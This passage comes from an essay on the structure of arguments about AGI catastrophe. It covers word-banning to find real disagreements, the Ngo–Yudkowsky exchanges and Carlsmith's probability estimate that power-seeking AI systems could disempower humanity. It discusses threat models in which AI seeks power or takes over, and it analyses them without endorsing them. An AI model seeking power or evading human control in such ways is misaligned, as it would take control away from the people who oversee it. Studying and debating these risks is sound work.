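Philosophers usually take the lesson to be that people have to apply rules of inference, and that no number of extra premises can replace doing so. Bensinger's premise 4 fills a real gap between his other premises and ruin. Carroll's C also connects premises to a conclusion, but it adds nothing, because A and B already imply Z. A critic who accepted all five of Bensinger's premises and then asked for a sixth to connect them to the conclusion would be behaving like the Tortoise.

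Carroll's problem is about the steps of an argument, but a critic can also keep asking for reasons to believe its premises. Ancient sceptics pointed out that a chain of reasons must go on forever, return to a claim already used, or stop at a claim with no further support.

All three are possible with "general intelligence is very powerful". A defender can support it with the power of science, support that with the history of medicine and engineering, and so on for as long as the critic keeps asking. They can say that a machine without such power wouldn't count as generally intelligent, which is circular and makes the premise true by definition. Or they can stop at something anyone can look up, such as the record of Go matches.

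The third option is often less arbitrary than it sounds. Davson-Galle points out that two people can avoid an endless regress only by accepting some "ultimate" premises without further support. One of his examples is opening a blind so that someone can see it is raining, after which nobody needs an argument for the rain. A chain of reasons only has to reach something that both people accept, even if someone could doubt it or add further steps. Fogelin's "framework propositions", the background commitments that he thought argument depends on, raise the question of whether two people might share too little for this to work.

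The philosopher W. V. Quine identified another limit in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He argued that we test claims against experience in groups, not one at a time. If a prediction fails, at least one of the claims behind it is false, but we can't deduce which.

Suppose someone expects AI's abilities to combine suddenly near the threshold of AGI, and then sees three years of smooth progress. They could give up that expectation, or they could keep it by deciding that AI was further from the threshold than they had thought or that the tests measured the wrong abilities. Breaking the premise into parts doesn't prevent people from defending it this way, and can make it easier, since each part is another claim they can give up to save the rest. But once the parts are written down, a critic can ask in advance which one the defender would give up first.

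### Banning the disputed word

Some premises are hard to break down only because the two sides mean different things by a word. The philosopher William James described a man walking around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing its front, its side, its back and its other side. People who already agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel have no more facts to discover that would settle the question.

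In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers offers a method for detecting disputes like this one. It works as follows:

1. Choose the word that may be causing the trouble, and ban it.
2. Using the remaining vocabulary, look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about. The disagreement must not be merely verbal, and resolving it must at least partly resolve the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not just about the word, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead.
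4. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, with one kind of exception.

If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, the parties can ban that one too and repeat the process. The method's great advantage is that they don't have to define the banned word first, since people often can't say exactly what they mean by a word they use perfectly well. Chalmers presents the method as a rule of thumb, not a mechanical test.

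The exception arises when the parties have no other words for what they disagree about. For example, two people might agree about everything that would happen if a doctor lied to a patient and about how everyone would feel, yet disagree about whether the doctor ought to lie. If they ban "ought", they may find that they can express the disagreement only with closely related words such as "should" and "right". If they ban those too, they can't state the disagreement at all, although it doesn't seem to be merely verbal. Chalmers calls a dispute like this a bedrock dispute, and a concept that gives rise to such disputes a bedrock concept.

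Chalmers doesn't assume that most disputes will turn out to be verbal. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he says he considers more philosophical disputes substantive than Rudolf Carnap did. Carnap tried to dissolve the mind–body problem and several others by treating them as verbal disputes.

A bedrock premise, unlike a bedrock concept, is a premise that its holder can't support with anything clearer or less disputed. A neighbour who says that the bakery closes early on Thursdays uses only ordinary concepts, and anyone can restate her claim, but it may be a bedrock premise for her if she has forgotten how she learned it. Someone else could support the same claim by reading the sign on the door.

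### "General intelligence" without the words

The method can be tried on the premise that the commenter asked Bensinger about. If the parties ban "general intelligence", "AGI" and "powerful", they can divide what he meant into four claims:

1. A single set of mental abilities, which evolved for other purposes, lets people do all the hard sciences.
2. People can build machines that have abilities as broad as these.
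3. Such machines will do science far better than people almost as soon as they can do it as well.
4. Being far better at science will give these machines a decisive advantage over humanity.

A sceptic might accept the first two claims and reject either of the others, so the dispute isn't merely verbal. The phrase "general intelligence" made it harder to see that these claims are separate. *General intelligence* warns about one form of this confusion. People tend to assume that a machine with abilities as broad as a human's would also perform at about the human level, because humans are the only known example of such broad abilities. A mind with a different design might not perform at that level, even if its abilities were equally broad.

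The first claim leaves room for disagreement about thresholds. A critic in one forum discussion doubted that there was any sharp threshold of generality left for AI to cross. The critic compared generality with Turing completeness, which is roughly a computer's ability to run any program given enough time and memory. Very simple machines have this ability, and there is no higher threshold of the same kind. If generality is similar, AI may cross the threshold while it is still weak and improve only gradually after that. The critic also asked what people would expect to see if there were no sharp threshold.

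The third claim needs to be broken down further because "far better" is vague. The parties could stop using that phrase and ask how long AI will take to go from doing the work of an ordinary researcher in any hard science to making ten years' worth of scientific progress in one year. A concerned person might say six months and a sceptic thirty years. They could then compare their reasons for the two figures.

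One of Bensinger's reasons is that training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. Suppose a developer trains a system on 10,000 computers and each copy needs one computer to run. When training ends, the developer has enough hardware to run 10,000 copies. The sceptic can accept this and reply that 10,000 scientists still have to wait for cells to grow and for telescopes to be built. The dispute is now partly about how much of science is thinking and how much is waiting. People who study laboratories may know more about this than either side.

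The parties can restate their disagreement in other words at every step of this exercise, so "general intelligence" is not a bedrock concept, at least as Bensinger uses it. His premise can be broken down at least twice. This doesn't produce agreement, since the two sides may give very different answers to the new questions. "Ought" is a better candidate for a bedrock concept, and it comes up in the dispute, described above, over whether an AI could understand that making paperclips is wrong and go on making them.

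### When readers tried it

A reader used almost exactly this method in the comments on *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*. The post argues that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, will not produce AGI within the next few decades because it lacks symbolic reasoning. The reader asked the author to set aside the word "intelligence" and name a capability that machines would need to take over or cause extinction, and that had a significant chance of existing in 500 years but no chance by 2043.

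The author didn't name one, and replied that current AI could not build the kind of models needed for planning and creativity. The author considered AI's ability to destroy humanity a largely separate question, and thought AI could already do so if somebody connected it to the nuclear arsenal. Banning one word had made it clear that the post was about when AGI will arrive and contained little about when AI will become dangerous.

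The discussion then moved to whether a language model could reliably tell what "it" refers to in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and in a similar sentence in which "it" tripped and fell. The author had not found one that could. A reader gave GPT-3 each sentence five times and reported ten correct answers. The author conceded that pointing to tasks AI fails at was not a very strong argument, but replied that the main argument was about what AI could already do. GPT-3 did worse on a logic question, answering correctly a little less than half the time even with help. Later models answer both kinds of question easily. Testing GPT-3 settled a small factual dispute within a few comments, but it hardly affected the larger one because the author's conclusion didn't depend on the result.

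Another reader complained that the author had defined "symbolic" in a way that assumed the conclusion. If so, "symbolic" was the next word to ban. The author answered that leading researchers on both sides agreed that AI needs some form of symbolic reasoning. But this agreement shows little if they mean different things by the word.

Readers of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* had a similar argument about the word "random". Bensinger had written that current methods were on track to produce AI that resembles a "randomly sampled" plan for reaching a goal more than a plan that brilliant humans would devise. Critics objected that gradient descent doesn't choose at random, because it strongly favours simple solutions. Other readers replied that "random" didn't exclude such a preference, and that Bensinger himself had weighted the plans by their length.

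At this point the dispute seemed to be only about a word, but one of the critics then restated it without relying on that word. The critic distinguished a preference for short plans from a preference for simple models of the world, which an AI then uses to produce its plans, and thought the second mattered more for whether AI will think like humans. Another reader accepted that training favours simple solutions but doubted that this helps much with alignment. This left a real disagreement about what kind of mind training tends to produce, which was more precise than the one they had started with.

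The method can also show that there is less to argue about than people thought. In a discussion about AI progress, one participant was baffled that anyone could see continuous progress from MuZero, a game-playing system, to language models, because the two are so different for alignment purposes. Another answered that progress can be continuous in speed and still bring important differences in kind. A reader who agreed with both asked whether they had tried banning the word "continuous". The second participant thought this was a good approach to such cases.

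### Does anyone claim that the core premises have no parts?

None of the defenders in these exchanges says that the central premises of the case for AGI risk can't be broken down. Bensinger says that the process has no natural end, which almost implies that they can be. In another discussion, someone who wanted two alignment researchers to explain the models behind their judgements acknowledged that this might be really hard and that they might not know how to do it, which is also a weaker claim than saying it's impossible. Philosophers such as Davson-Galle argue that every chain of reasons between people has to stop somewhere, but that doesn't mean it has to stop at the premises people dispute about AGI.

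A person may decline to break a premise down for one of three reasons. They may not have managed it yet, as with Bensinger and the "basic mental machinery" of science. They may think it isn't worth doing for their audience, as with the premise about souls. Or they may think it can't be done.

The last claim is much harder to defend. One way would be to show that nobody can support the premise without assuming it. Carroll's story suggests that basic rules of logic are like this, and David Hume argued the same about the belief that the future will resemble the past. But people can argue about whether AI will surpass human scientists soon after matching them by using evidence from computing, evolution and the history of science, without assuming the answer. A defender who runs out of reasons for this premise has shown only that it is a bedrock premise for them.

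Other people may be able to continue where that defender stopped. A person who expects a jump may have only a strong feeling about it, but AI Impacts has collected several reasons that people have proposed for expecting one near AGI. Those reasons may not have produced the person's feeling, and refuting them might not change it. This matters little to a critic who wants to know whether there will be a jump, but more to one who wants to know why this person is so confident.

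Some defenders also have reasons they prefer not to give. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger says that AGI could well arrive in 5 or 15 years but declines to argue for this beyond pointing to recent progress. Arguing further would require discussing how people might build AGI, and he thinks that better public understanding of this could make it arrive sooner. His premise has parts, but he considers it harmful to debate them in public. A critic can't easily tell whether he has further reasons, and must either trust him or look for evidence elsewhere.

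## What if the grounds are a general theory or expert judgement?

Some people who expect catastrophe can state premises but say their confidence comes instead from a general understanding of how capable minds work. Yudkowsky defended this position in September 2021 in online conversations with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic alignment researcher.

Ngo and Yudkowsky began by asking whether AI could do useful intellectual work, such as alignment research, before it became dangerous. Ngo thought an AI might understand the world better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky thought understanding the world and pursuing goals in it have more in common than people realise. He compared doing science to driving red cars, and taking over the world to driving blue ones. A system that learns to drive red cars, he said, will be very close to driving blue ones, even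 if it has never seen a blue car.

He called the shared ability "consequentialism", by which he meant searching for actions whose predicted results score highly by some standard, not the ethical theory of the same name. People find food even in very different environments, so something in them must be searching for whatever actions lead to food. Scientists search in the same way for experiments whose results will distinguish between hypotheses.

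Expected utility theory is the formal version of this idea. An agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, so a 50% chance of something worth 10 scores 5 and beats a certainty of something worth 4. One argument for the theory is that agents who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone would pay a pound to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. A trader could take all three pounds and leave them with the tea they started with.

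Yudkowsky doubted that he could convey his understanding by explaining it. He thought people might need to work through a few dozen cases like this one, and he didn't know which exercises to set. When he refuted one design for a safe AGI, people came back with a more complicated one. They reminded him of inventors of perpetual motion machines, whose errors eventually become so complicated that the inventors can't follow the refutation.

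### Ngo asks for predictions

When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again on 14 September, Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they already have, and he thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this.

Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions are so basic that everyone knows them already. For example, if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared this with evolutionary theory's prediction that people enjoy sex. Nobody finds that prediction impressive, but it is still evidence for evolution, because organisms could have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. He added that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general optimisation we have, and that anyone who refuses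 to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without saying so.

Ngo thought that having only two examples made the theory's lack of new predictions about them more worrying. Yudkowsky suspected him of applying this standard selectively, and asked whether he had demanded detailed predictions from an essay by Christiano arguing for a gradual transition to advanced AI. The question was fair because a sceptic's forecast also depends on some theory of how AI will develop.

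Ngo then counted probability theory as a deep theory that had made new predictions, and gave most applications of the central limit theorem as examples. The theorem says roughly that averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a prediction of expected utility theory, which seemed too easy to him.

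In a later comment in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), Yudkowsky clarifies his distinction between two kinds of theory. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it gained support when astronomers used it to find Neptune. Probability theory is mathematics, so a discovery like that could not confirm it. For a theory of this second kind, people should ask how we know that a particular thing in the world resembles the mathematics.

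Yudkowsky was right that not every powerful theory needs a successful advance prediction like that of Neptune. But his forecast depends on the claim that future AI will resemble an agent that maximises expected utility, which is a claim about the world, as Newton's was. Ngo also raised the more basic question of whether the abstraction was definite enough to yield predictions at all. Fluid dynamics isn't a theory of recessions just because people say that money "flows" and economies can be "turbulent". Ngo would have preferred a full explanation of consequentialism, but he asked for predictions instead because Yudkowsky found that explanation so hard to give.

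One reader did supply a new prediction. Bacteria can often turn one substance into another and back, which uses energy. If they use their resources efficiently, they should suppress one of the two reactions at any given time. More generally, biologists should be able to assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable substances into less valuable ones. If they found an exception and could find no hidden benefit to the cell, the reader would count it as strong evidence against the theory. Ngo welcomed the example and wanted more like it. It shows that people can test the theory, although efficiency in bacteria is weak evidence about what an AI will want.

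Yudkowsky also predicted that, before the world ended, no AI would make two strawberries that were identical down to their cells, though not their molecules. He expected the first system that could do this to also be able to end the world. Ngo found this prediction useful because it is specific enough to be shown wrong.

### Rejecting a machine before finding its fault

Suppose an inventor shows an engineer a wheel fitted with magnets and says it will turn forever and drive a pump. The engineer says it won't, but she doesn't yet know which part will fail when the inventor asks. She can still be confident, because energy is conserved however anyone arranges the magnets, and the inventor has given her no reason to expect an exception.

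Her confidence depends on how strong the law is. As one reader of the conversation explained, energy is conserved because the laws of physics stay the same over time. A working machine would mean that physicists were wrong about that as well.

Her confidence also depends on whether the law applies to the machine in front of her. Another reader said that if he saw an engine more efficient than a Carnot engine, the theoretical ideal, he would look for a hidden source of energy. Someone pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines. A heat engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin can convert at most 40% of its heat input into work. An electric motor can be over 90% efficient without breaking any law, so an engineer who applied the heat engine limit to it would reject a machine that works.

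Yudkowsky claimed less certainty about AGI risk than an engineer would have about perpetual motion. If the question were one of thermodynamics, he said, he would simply tell people that they couldn't build the machine. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who has to guess which way is north and should be less confident than someone with a map. His comparison with perpetual motion explains why arguing with optimists frustrates him, but it doesn't justify the same confidence. He was still very pessimistic. He put the chance that a "miracle", his word for a favourable surprise, would save humanity at less than 10%, partly because he thought people were not prepared to take advantage of one.

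Ngo had several reasons to doubt that the theory carries over to AI. Humans evolved in harsh environments that rewarded seeking power, whereas developers can train an AI mostly on scientific problems. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning tasks without being very good at pursuing goals. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 had mostly memorised shallow patterns, but he later granted that it was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

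The comparison with evolution also matters for the dispute about sudden jumps in AI capabilities, since human technology advanced enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo argued that chimpanzees' ancestors had almost no accumulated culture, so evolution was not selecting them for the ability to develop technology. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so he did not expect later systems to make a similar leap by gaining access to that culture.

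Yudkowsky's own record was another reason for doubt. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson around 2008, he argued that AI could advance very quickly by improving itself. Deep learning then produced rapid progress without self-improvement. Yudkowsky said that his argument had been about what happens once AI is already advanced, and might still be correct. He compared the mistake to worrying about whether an app can handle a million users when the company will fail earlier because it can't hire enough programmers.

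Ngo replied that a forecast based on such an argument relies on the implicit premise that nothing else will make the theory much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to say such things out loud. This exchange shows how asking for explicit assumptions can help. Yudkowsky could not list everything behind his understanding of minds, but he could accept a premise his forecast needed once somebody else had identified it. They still disagreed about how likely the premise was to be true. Ngo thought another surprising revolution in AI would weaken the case for catastrophe, while Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect a surprise in that particular place.

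### Putting a judgement into words

The commenter adamShimi suggested a middle position based on the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Experts can reject some of the many proposed solutions without finding the mistake, because they know of theorems, called "barriers", showing that whole classes of proof cannot work.

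One barrier applies to proofs that would still be valid if computers could consult an "oracle" that answered certain questions in a single step. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so no proof of this kind can settle whether P equals NP without an oracle. An expert who recognises such a proof can reject it immediately, and if the proof's author is sceptical, they can check the reason.

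AdamShimi wanted Yudkowsky to do the same for alignment by stating what generates his verdicts, so that others could test it, though he admitted that this might be too hard. Yudkowsky came close to stating a barrier in *Shah and Yudkowsky*, when Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised Ngo's hope that fairly narrow AI could help with alignment. Yudkowsky compared this hope to asking for "nonwet water". He thought that AI good enough to do the research would be dangerous whatever method it used, because the work itself is so powerful.

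This might be stated as a barrier: "Any AI that can do enough to save the world can also destroy it." A critic could attack it by describing one exception. Unlike the barriers in computer science, it hasn't been proved, so a proposal that violates it might still work. But it gives critics a more definite claim to discuss than Yudkowsky's feeling that a design will fail.

Ngo himself defended learning from cases. He expected a general account of Yudkowsky's method to help researchers less than corrections of their specific mistakes. Yudkowsky had already written at length about how to think, and had later concluded that the hard part was learning to practise it. AdamShimi thought researchers needed both the general account and the corrections, because without an explanation Yudkowsky would have to correct each new person separately, and the published corrections hadn't taught people much.

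People can know more than they can say. A vet who has examined thousands of dogs may notice that one is ill before she can name a symptom. Her judgement is good partly because she usually finds out later whether she was right, and a colleague can check her record. Alignment researchers rarely get such feedback. Ngo pointed out that they often have no sign of whether they are going in the right direction, and nobody has yet watched a superhuman AI succeed or fail, so years of practice may make a researcher's judgements consistent but not accurate.

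Successful predictions matter more to other people than to the researcher, because other people can check them without sharing the researcher's intuition. One commenter argued that someone with a good record of reasoning should trust a strong intuition and assume that they are not a crank. Ngo agreed, but he was asking what everyone else should believe if they don't have time to acquire the intuition.

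### Who predicted what?

Around April 2026, a LessWrong user who does not work on alignment reassessed *AGI Ruin* point by point. The reviewer still agreed with most of Yudkowsky's list but concluded that events had better supported Christiano, who had published a partial rebuttal in 2022. Christiano had expected AIs to learn from many short tasks and to speed up research by working with people, and by 2026 developers were training and using AI in much this way. The reviewer also complained that much of Yudkowsky's argument depended on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful".

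Yudkowsky often answers this kind of criticism by saying that you can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path. This is sometimes true. You can predict that an ice cube will melt in a warm room without being able to predict the shape of the puddle. The reviewer replied that if other people have predicted the path well, they may understand the mechanics better. That is a reason to take them more seriously, mostly on questions similar to the ones they got right.

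The commenters disagreed on the score. One thought the gap between the two men was not very large and mentioned that Christiano had lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had given at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Christiano had given about 8%. AI did reach it. If the figures were exactly 16% and 8%, this result would double the odds of Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's, which is useful but modest evidence.

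Another commenter remembered that, around 2018, MIRI's writings seemed to predict an AI that would improve itself within days or months, before any comparable AI existed. People now said this had only been a possibility. Someone else cited a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky that left the speed open but emphasised preparing for the fastest case. Both commenters may be describing the same texts accurately. A writer who keeps discussing one scenario without giving it a probability leaves readers to guess how likely it is, and nobody can score the guess afterwards.

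They also disagreed about the red and blue cars. The reviewer thought the comparison had turned out to be wrong, because developers spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills and those skills improve fastest. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky had never denied that an AI could be good only at chess. The commenter took him to mean that AI capable of the work people most need, such as alignment research, would also be capable of dangerous things, and added that each new generation of models tends to improve at many tasks together. Another reader thought the new training behind OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, had brought little general improvement. This reader had seen some chance of much more, but was not especially surprised by the result.

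Yudkowsky has made some forecasts that people can check. In September 2022 he posted a prediction market question about whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would look inside a language model and find a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to scientists in 2006. His bets lowered the market's probability to 25%. Even so, a commenter wasn't sure whether he doubted the researchers' methods or expected the patterns to be familiar.

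### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI's recent success in mathematics bears on several of these expectations. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that his theory did not rule out an AI with superhuman skill at formal proofs and little inclination to pursue goals in the world. In a discussion with Ngo, he was also "pretty fine" with the idea that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended. A proof found with AI followed in November 2026. It neither refutes his theory nor gives it much support, because he had allowed for such a proof without predicting it.

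The results fit his expectations about methods less well. He suspected that adding more layers to systems like GPT-3 would not be enough to reach AGI. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so they have not tested layers alone. But they reached research-level mathematics by extending language models, without replacing deep learning with something fundamentally new.

They also did it with general-purpose systems. The theorem-prover that Yudkowsky considered fairly safe was a shallow one that would memorise patterns and search through huge numbers of possible steps. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument that settles a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The paper on the result bears the name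 of Claude, which also writes software and holds conversations. This fits Yudkowsky's view that intellectual abilities tend to come together. It also gives some support to Ngo, who expected AI to do important intellectual work before it became able and inclined to take over. In 2021 Yudkowsky was not very worried about an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot" that had trained only on subjects like mathematics, but more concerned about one at Einstein's level.

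The evidence about sudden jumps is mixed. The reviewer wrote in the spring that there had been no sharp gain in capability. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. By AI Impacts' measure, this is a jump of more than 34 years of progress.

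However, a jump in results doesn't require a jump in ability. If most pupils in a class are just below the pass mark and each improves by two marks a month, nearly all of them may pass in the same month, although none suddenly improved. AI's mathematical ability may have risen just as steadily until it was enough for many famous problems at once. One commenter on the reassessment had suggested that danger might also stay close to zero through many small improvements and then rise quickly. If so, steady progress in AI would be less reassuring than it seems.

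Yudkowsky regarded designing nanomachinery as a different order of problem from proving the Riemann hypothesis, because only the machinery could change who controls the world. Mathematical proofs therefore don't directly test his claim that any AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it, and they don't show what goals an AI would pursue if it had the chance to seize power. The strawberry forecast also remains untested. If AI safely did useful alignment research, that would be much better evidence for Ngo's view. But it would be harder to recognise, because a method for aligning superhuman AI might look sound until somebody relies on it, whereas a computer can check a formal proof line by line.

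## How much do probabilities and formal models add?

Some people have tried to make arguments about AGI risk more precise by assigning a probability to each premise or turning part of the argument into a formal model.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He hoped that numbers would help people disagree more productively.

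He considered only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help them. He called these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He gave each of the six premises a credence assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the credences gives his probability that all six premises are true.

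| By 2070: | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
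| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explained each figure briefly. On premise 3, he expected it to be very hard to make a system that wouldn't seek power in any situation. But developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually encounters, and he was much less sure how hard that would be. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far from the end of human control and might frighten people into acting.

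The total is very sensitive to small changes in the credences. Suppose two readers accept Carlsmith's six premises. One adds 10 percentage points to each of his first five credences and gets 12%, while the other subtracts 10 points from the same five and gets 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high credences gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

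In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The first reader's figures show that this didn't require a large change in his view of any one premise. The note announcing the change gives a new total but no new credences for the six premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to think more likely.

### Where two calculations differ

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

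This is more than 13 times Carlsmith's figure, and most of the difference comes from two premises. Soares's credence is 2.25 times Carlsmith's on premise 3 and about 2.4 times on premise 5, which together make his total more than five times as high. The other four premises together add a further factor of only 2.5. They therefore disagreed mainly about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop dangerous ones, and much less about when the technology will arrive.

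Their discussion of the second question soon turned to specific technologies. Carlsmith found it harder to tell a convincing story of AI taking over without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Soares thought that such methods would be available and that designing them mostly required thinking well enough. A biologist could help assess that claim without having an opinion about AGI risk as a whole.

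The comparison isn't exact. Soares said he was using his own, broader concept of a dangerous AI system instead of Carlsmith's, and that this might explain some of the disagreement. He also got 77% instead of 69% when he used a shorter version of the argument with three premises, which made him suspect that longer lists of premises were pulling his estimates down.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had criticised this style of estimate before. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection with an example from politics. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, which comes to about 2% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance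 of the nomination at 75%.

Silver's original 2% may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. The mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already won four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the next two. Suppose a stranger says she has a master key to a corridor with six locked doors, and you think there is a 50% chance that she is telling the truth. Her chance of opening all six is close to 50%, because if the first door opens, she almost certainly has the key and will open the other five too. Treating each door as a separate 50% chance would wrongly give 1.6%.

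The entry gives two more reasons such estimates come out too low. People avoid extreme probabilities, so an author can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Authors also list stages that turn out to be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump already had enough delegates.

Soares thought Carlsmith had probably made the same mistake. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will give each about 50% and end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. But Carlsmith's credences were not all close to 50%, and his three-premise version gave 4.6%, almost the same as the 5.1% from six premises. Assigning 50% to every premise would have made the three-premise figure eight times the six-premise one. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he wrote the shorter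 version afterwards and tried to keep the two consistent.

Carlsmith agreed that the danger was real but replied that some claims consist of many separate conditions. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thought a good argument should include whatever connects its steps as a premise. In Silver's case, that premise could have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AGI, Carlsmith suggested a sudden rise in capability or a generally incompetent response from society. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when AGI will arrive, so learning about one should not much change a person's view of the other.

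Multiplying the credences for each step gives the correct result whenever the credences are correct, so Yudkowsky goes too far in calling the whole method "a doomed methodology". Someone who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly still depends on all the steps, but without examining them.

### Many routes to the same place

Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a list of ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. For example, APS systems might not be possible, or there might be little incentive to build them. This version gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares answered that it repeats the bias, because a long list of ways to survive makes survival look likely, just as a long list of steps to disaster makes disaster look unlikely. He suggested asking instead what survival requires.

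As an illustration, he said that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is good at it. If these conditions have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, all three hold only 22.5% of the time. These were not his real numbers, but they show how someone moderately uncertain about each condition can arrive at a 77.5% chance of disaster.

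Carlsmith replied that this result depends mostly on the claim that humanity needs all three to survive. If humanity always survives when it has all three, and has a 20% chance of surviving when one or more is missing, its overall chance rises to 38%. If that 20% is changed to 50%, the overall chance is 61%. The claim that all three are necessary is itself a premise that needs its own credence.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, defends the general picture behind the example and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. A disjunctive claim is true if any of several things happens. Soares thinks that most possible outcomes, not just a few, are ruin and that humanity must follow a narrow path to avoid them.

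*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that a list of routes to disaster can mislead as easily as a list of steps, by inflating the estimate. If a writer gives each of ten independent routes a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. A reader who gives each route 2% gets 18%. Few people have a strong sense of the difference between a 2% and a 10% chance of something that has never happened.

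The routes may also share a requirement. The sceptical *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* gives the example of predicting that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. This sounds likely when we consider that she may be hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine, but less likely when we consider that she must have money, need something and find the shop open. Similarly, if all ten routes to disaster require a kind of AGI that has only a 50% chance of existing, the 65% falls to 33%.

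One commenter on that post pointed out that people can logically write any such claim as a set of either alternatives or requirements. The choice of form therefore can't determine how likely the claim is. Another commenter told the author that being able to list requirements did not show that risk was low, and asked which requirements actually existed.

Most real arguments combine both forms. Bensinger's case in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is mainly a chain, but one of its claims is that AGI could quickly outperform humans at science, and he says this claim has a "disjunctive character". Greater speed alone might be enough, as might greater mathematical ability, so a critic who refutes one of these advantages barely weakens the claim.

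The routes can also interact in practice. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful models may reduce some dangers while making it easier for a few people to concentrate power. A government can't simply close the routes one by one, because closing one may open another.

### Ignorance and chance

A person may give a credence of 50% because strong evidence on both sides happens to balance, or because they have no idea. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that the second situation is far more common with AGI, and that a single probability hides it.

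He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with three visible sides. One has a star on it, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. He then distinguishes three quantities:

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Only one side definitely has a star, so the belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, or 17%.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim. Two sides definitely have no star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%.
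- *Probability*, in this example, comes from assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. One visible side in three has a star, so the probability is 33%.

The gap between belief and plausibility corresponds to the half of the die that nobody has seen. Someone who assumed that each hidden side was equally likely to have a star or be blank would put the probability of rolling a star at 42%. Belief and plausibility would stay the same, because they don't depend on any assumption about the hidden sides.

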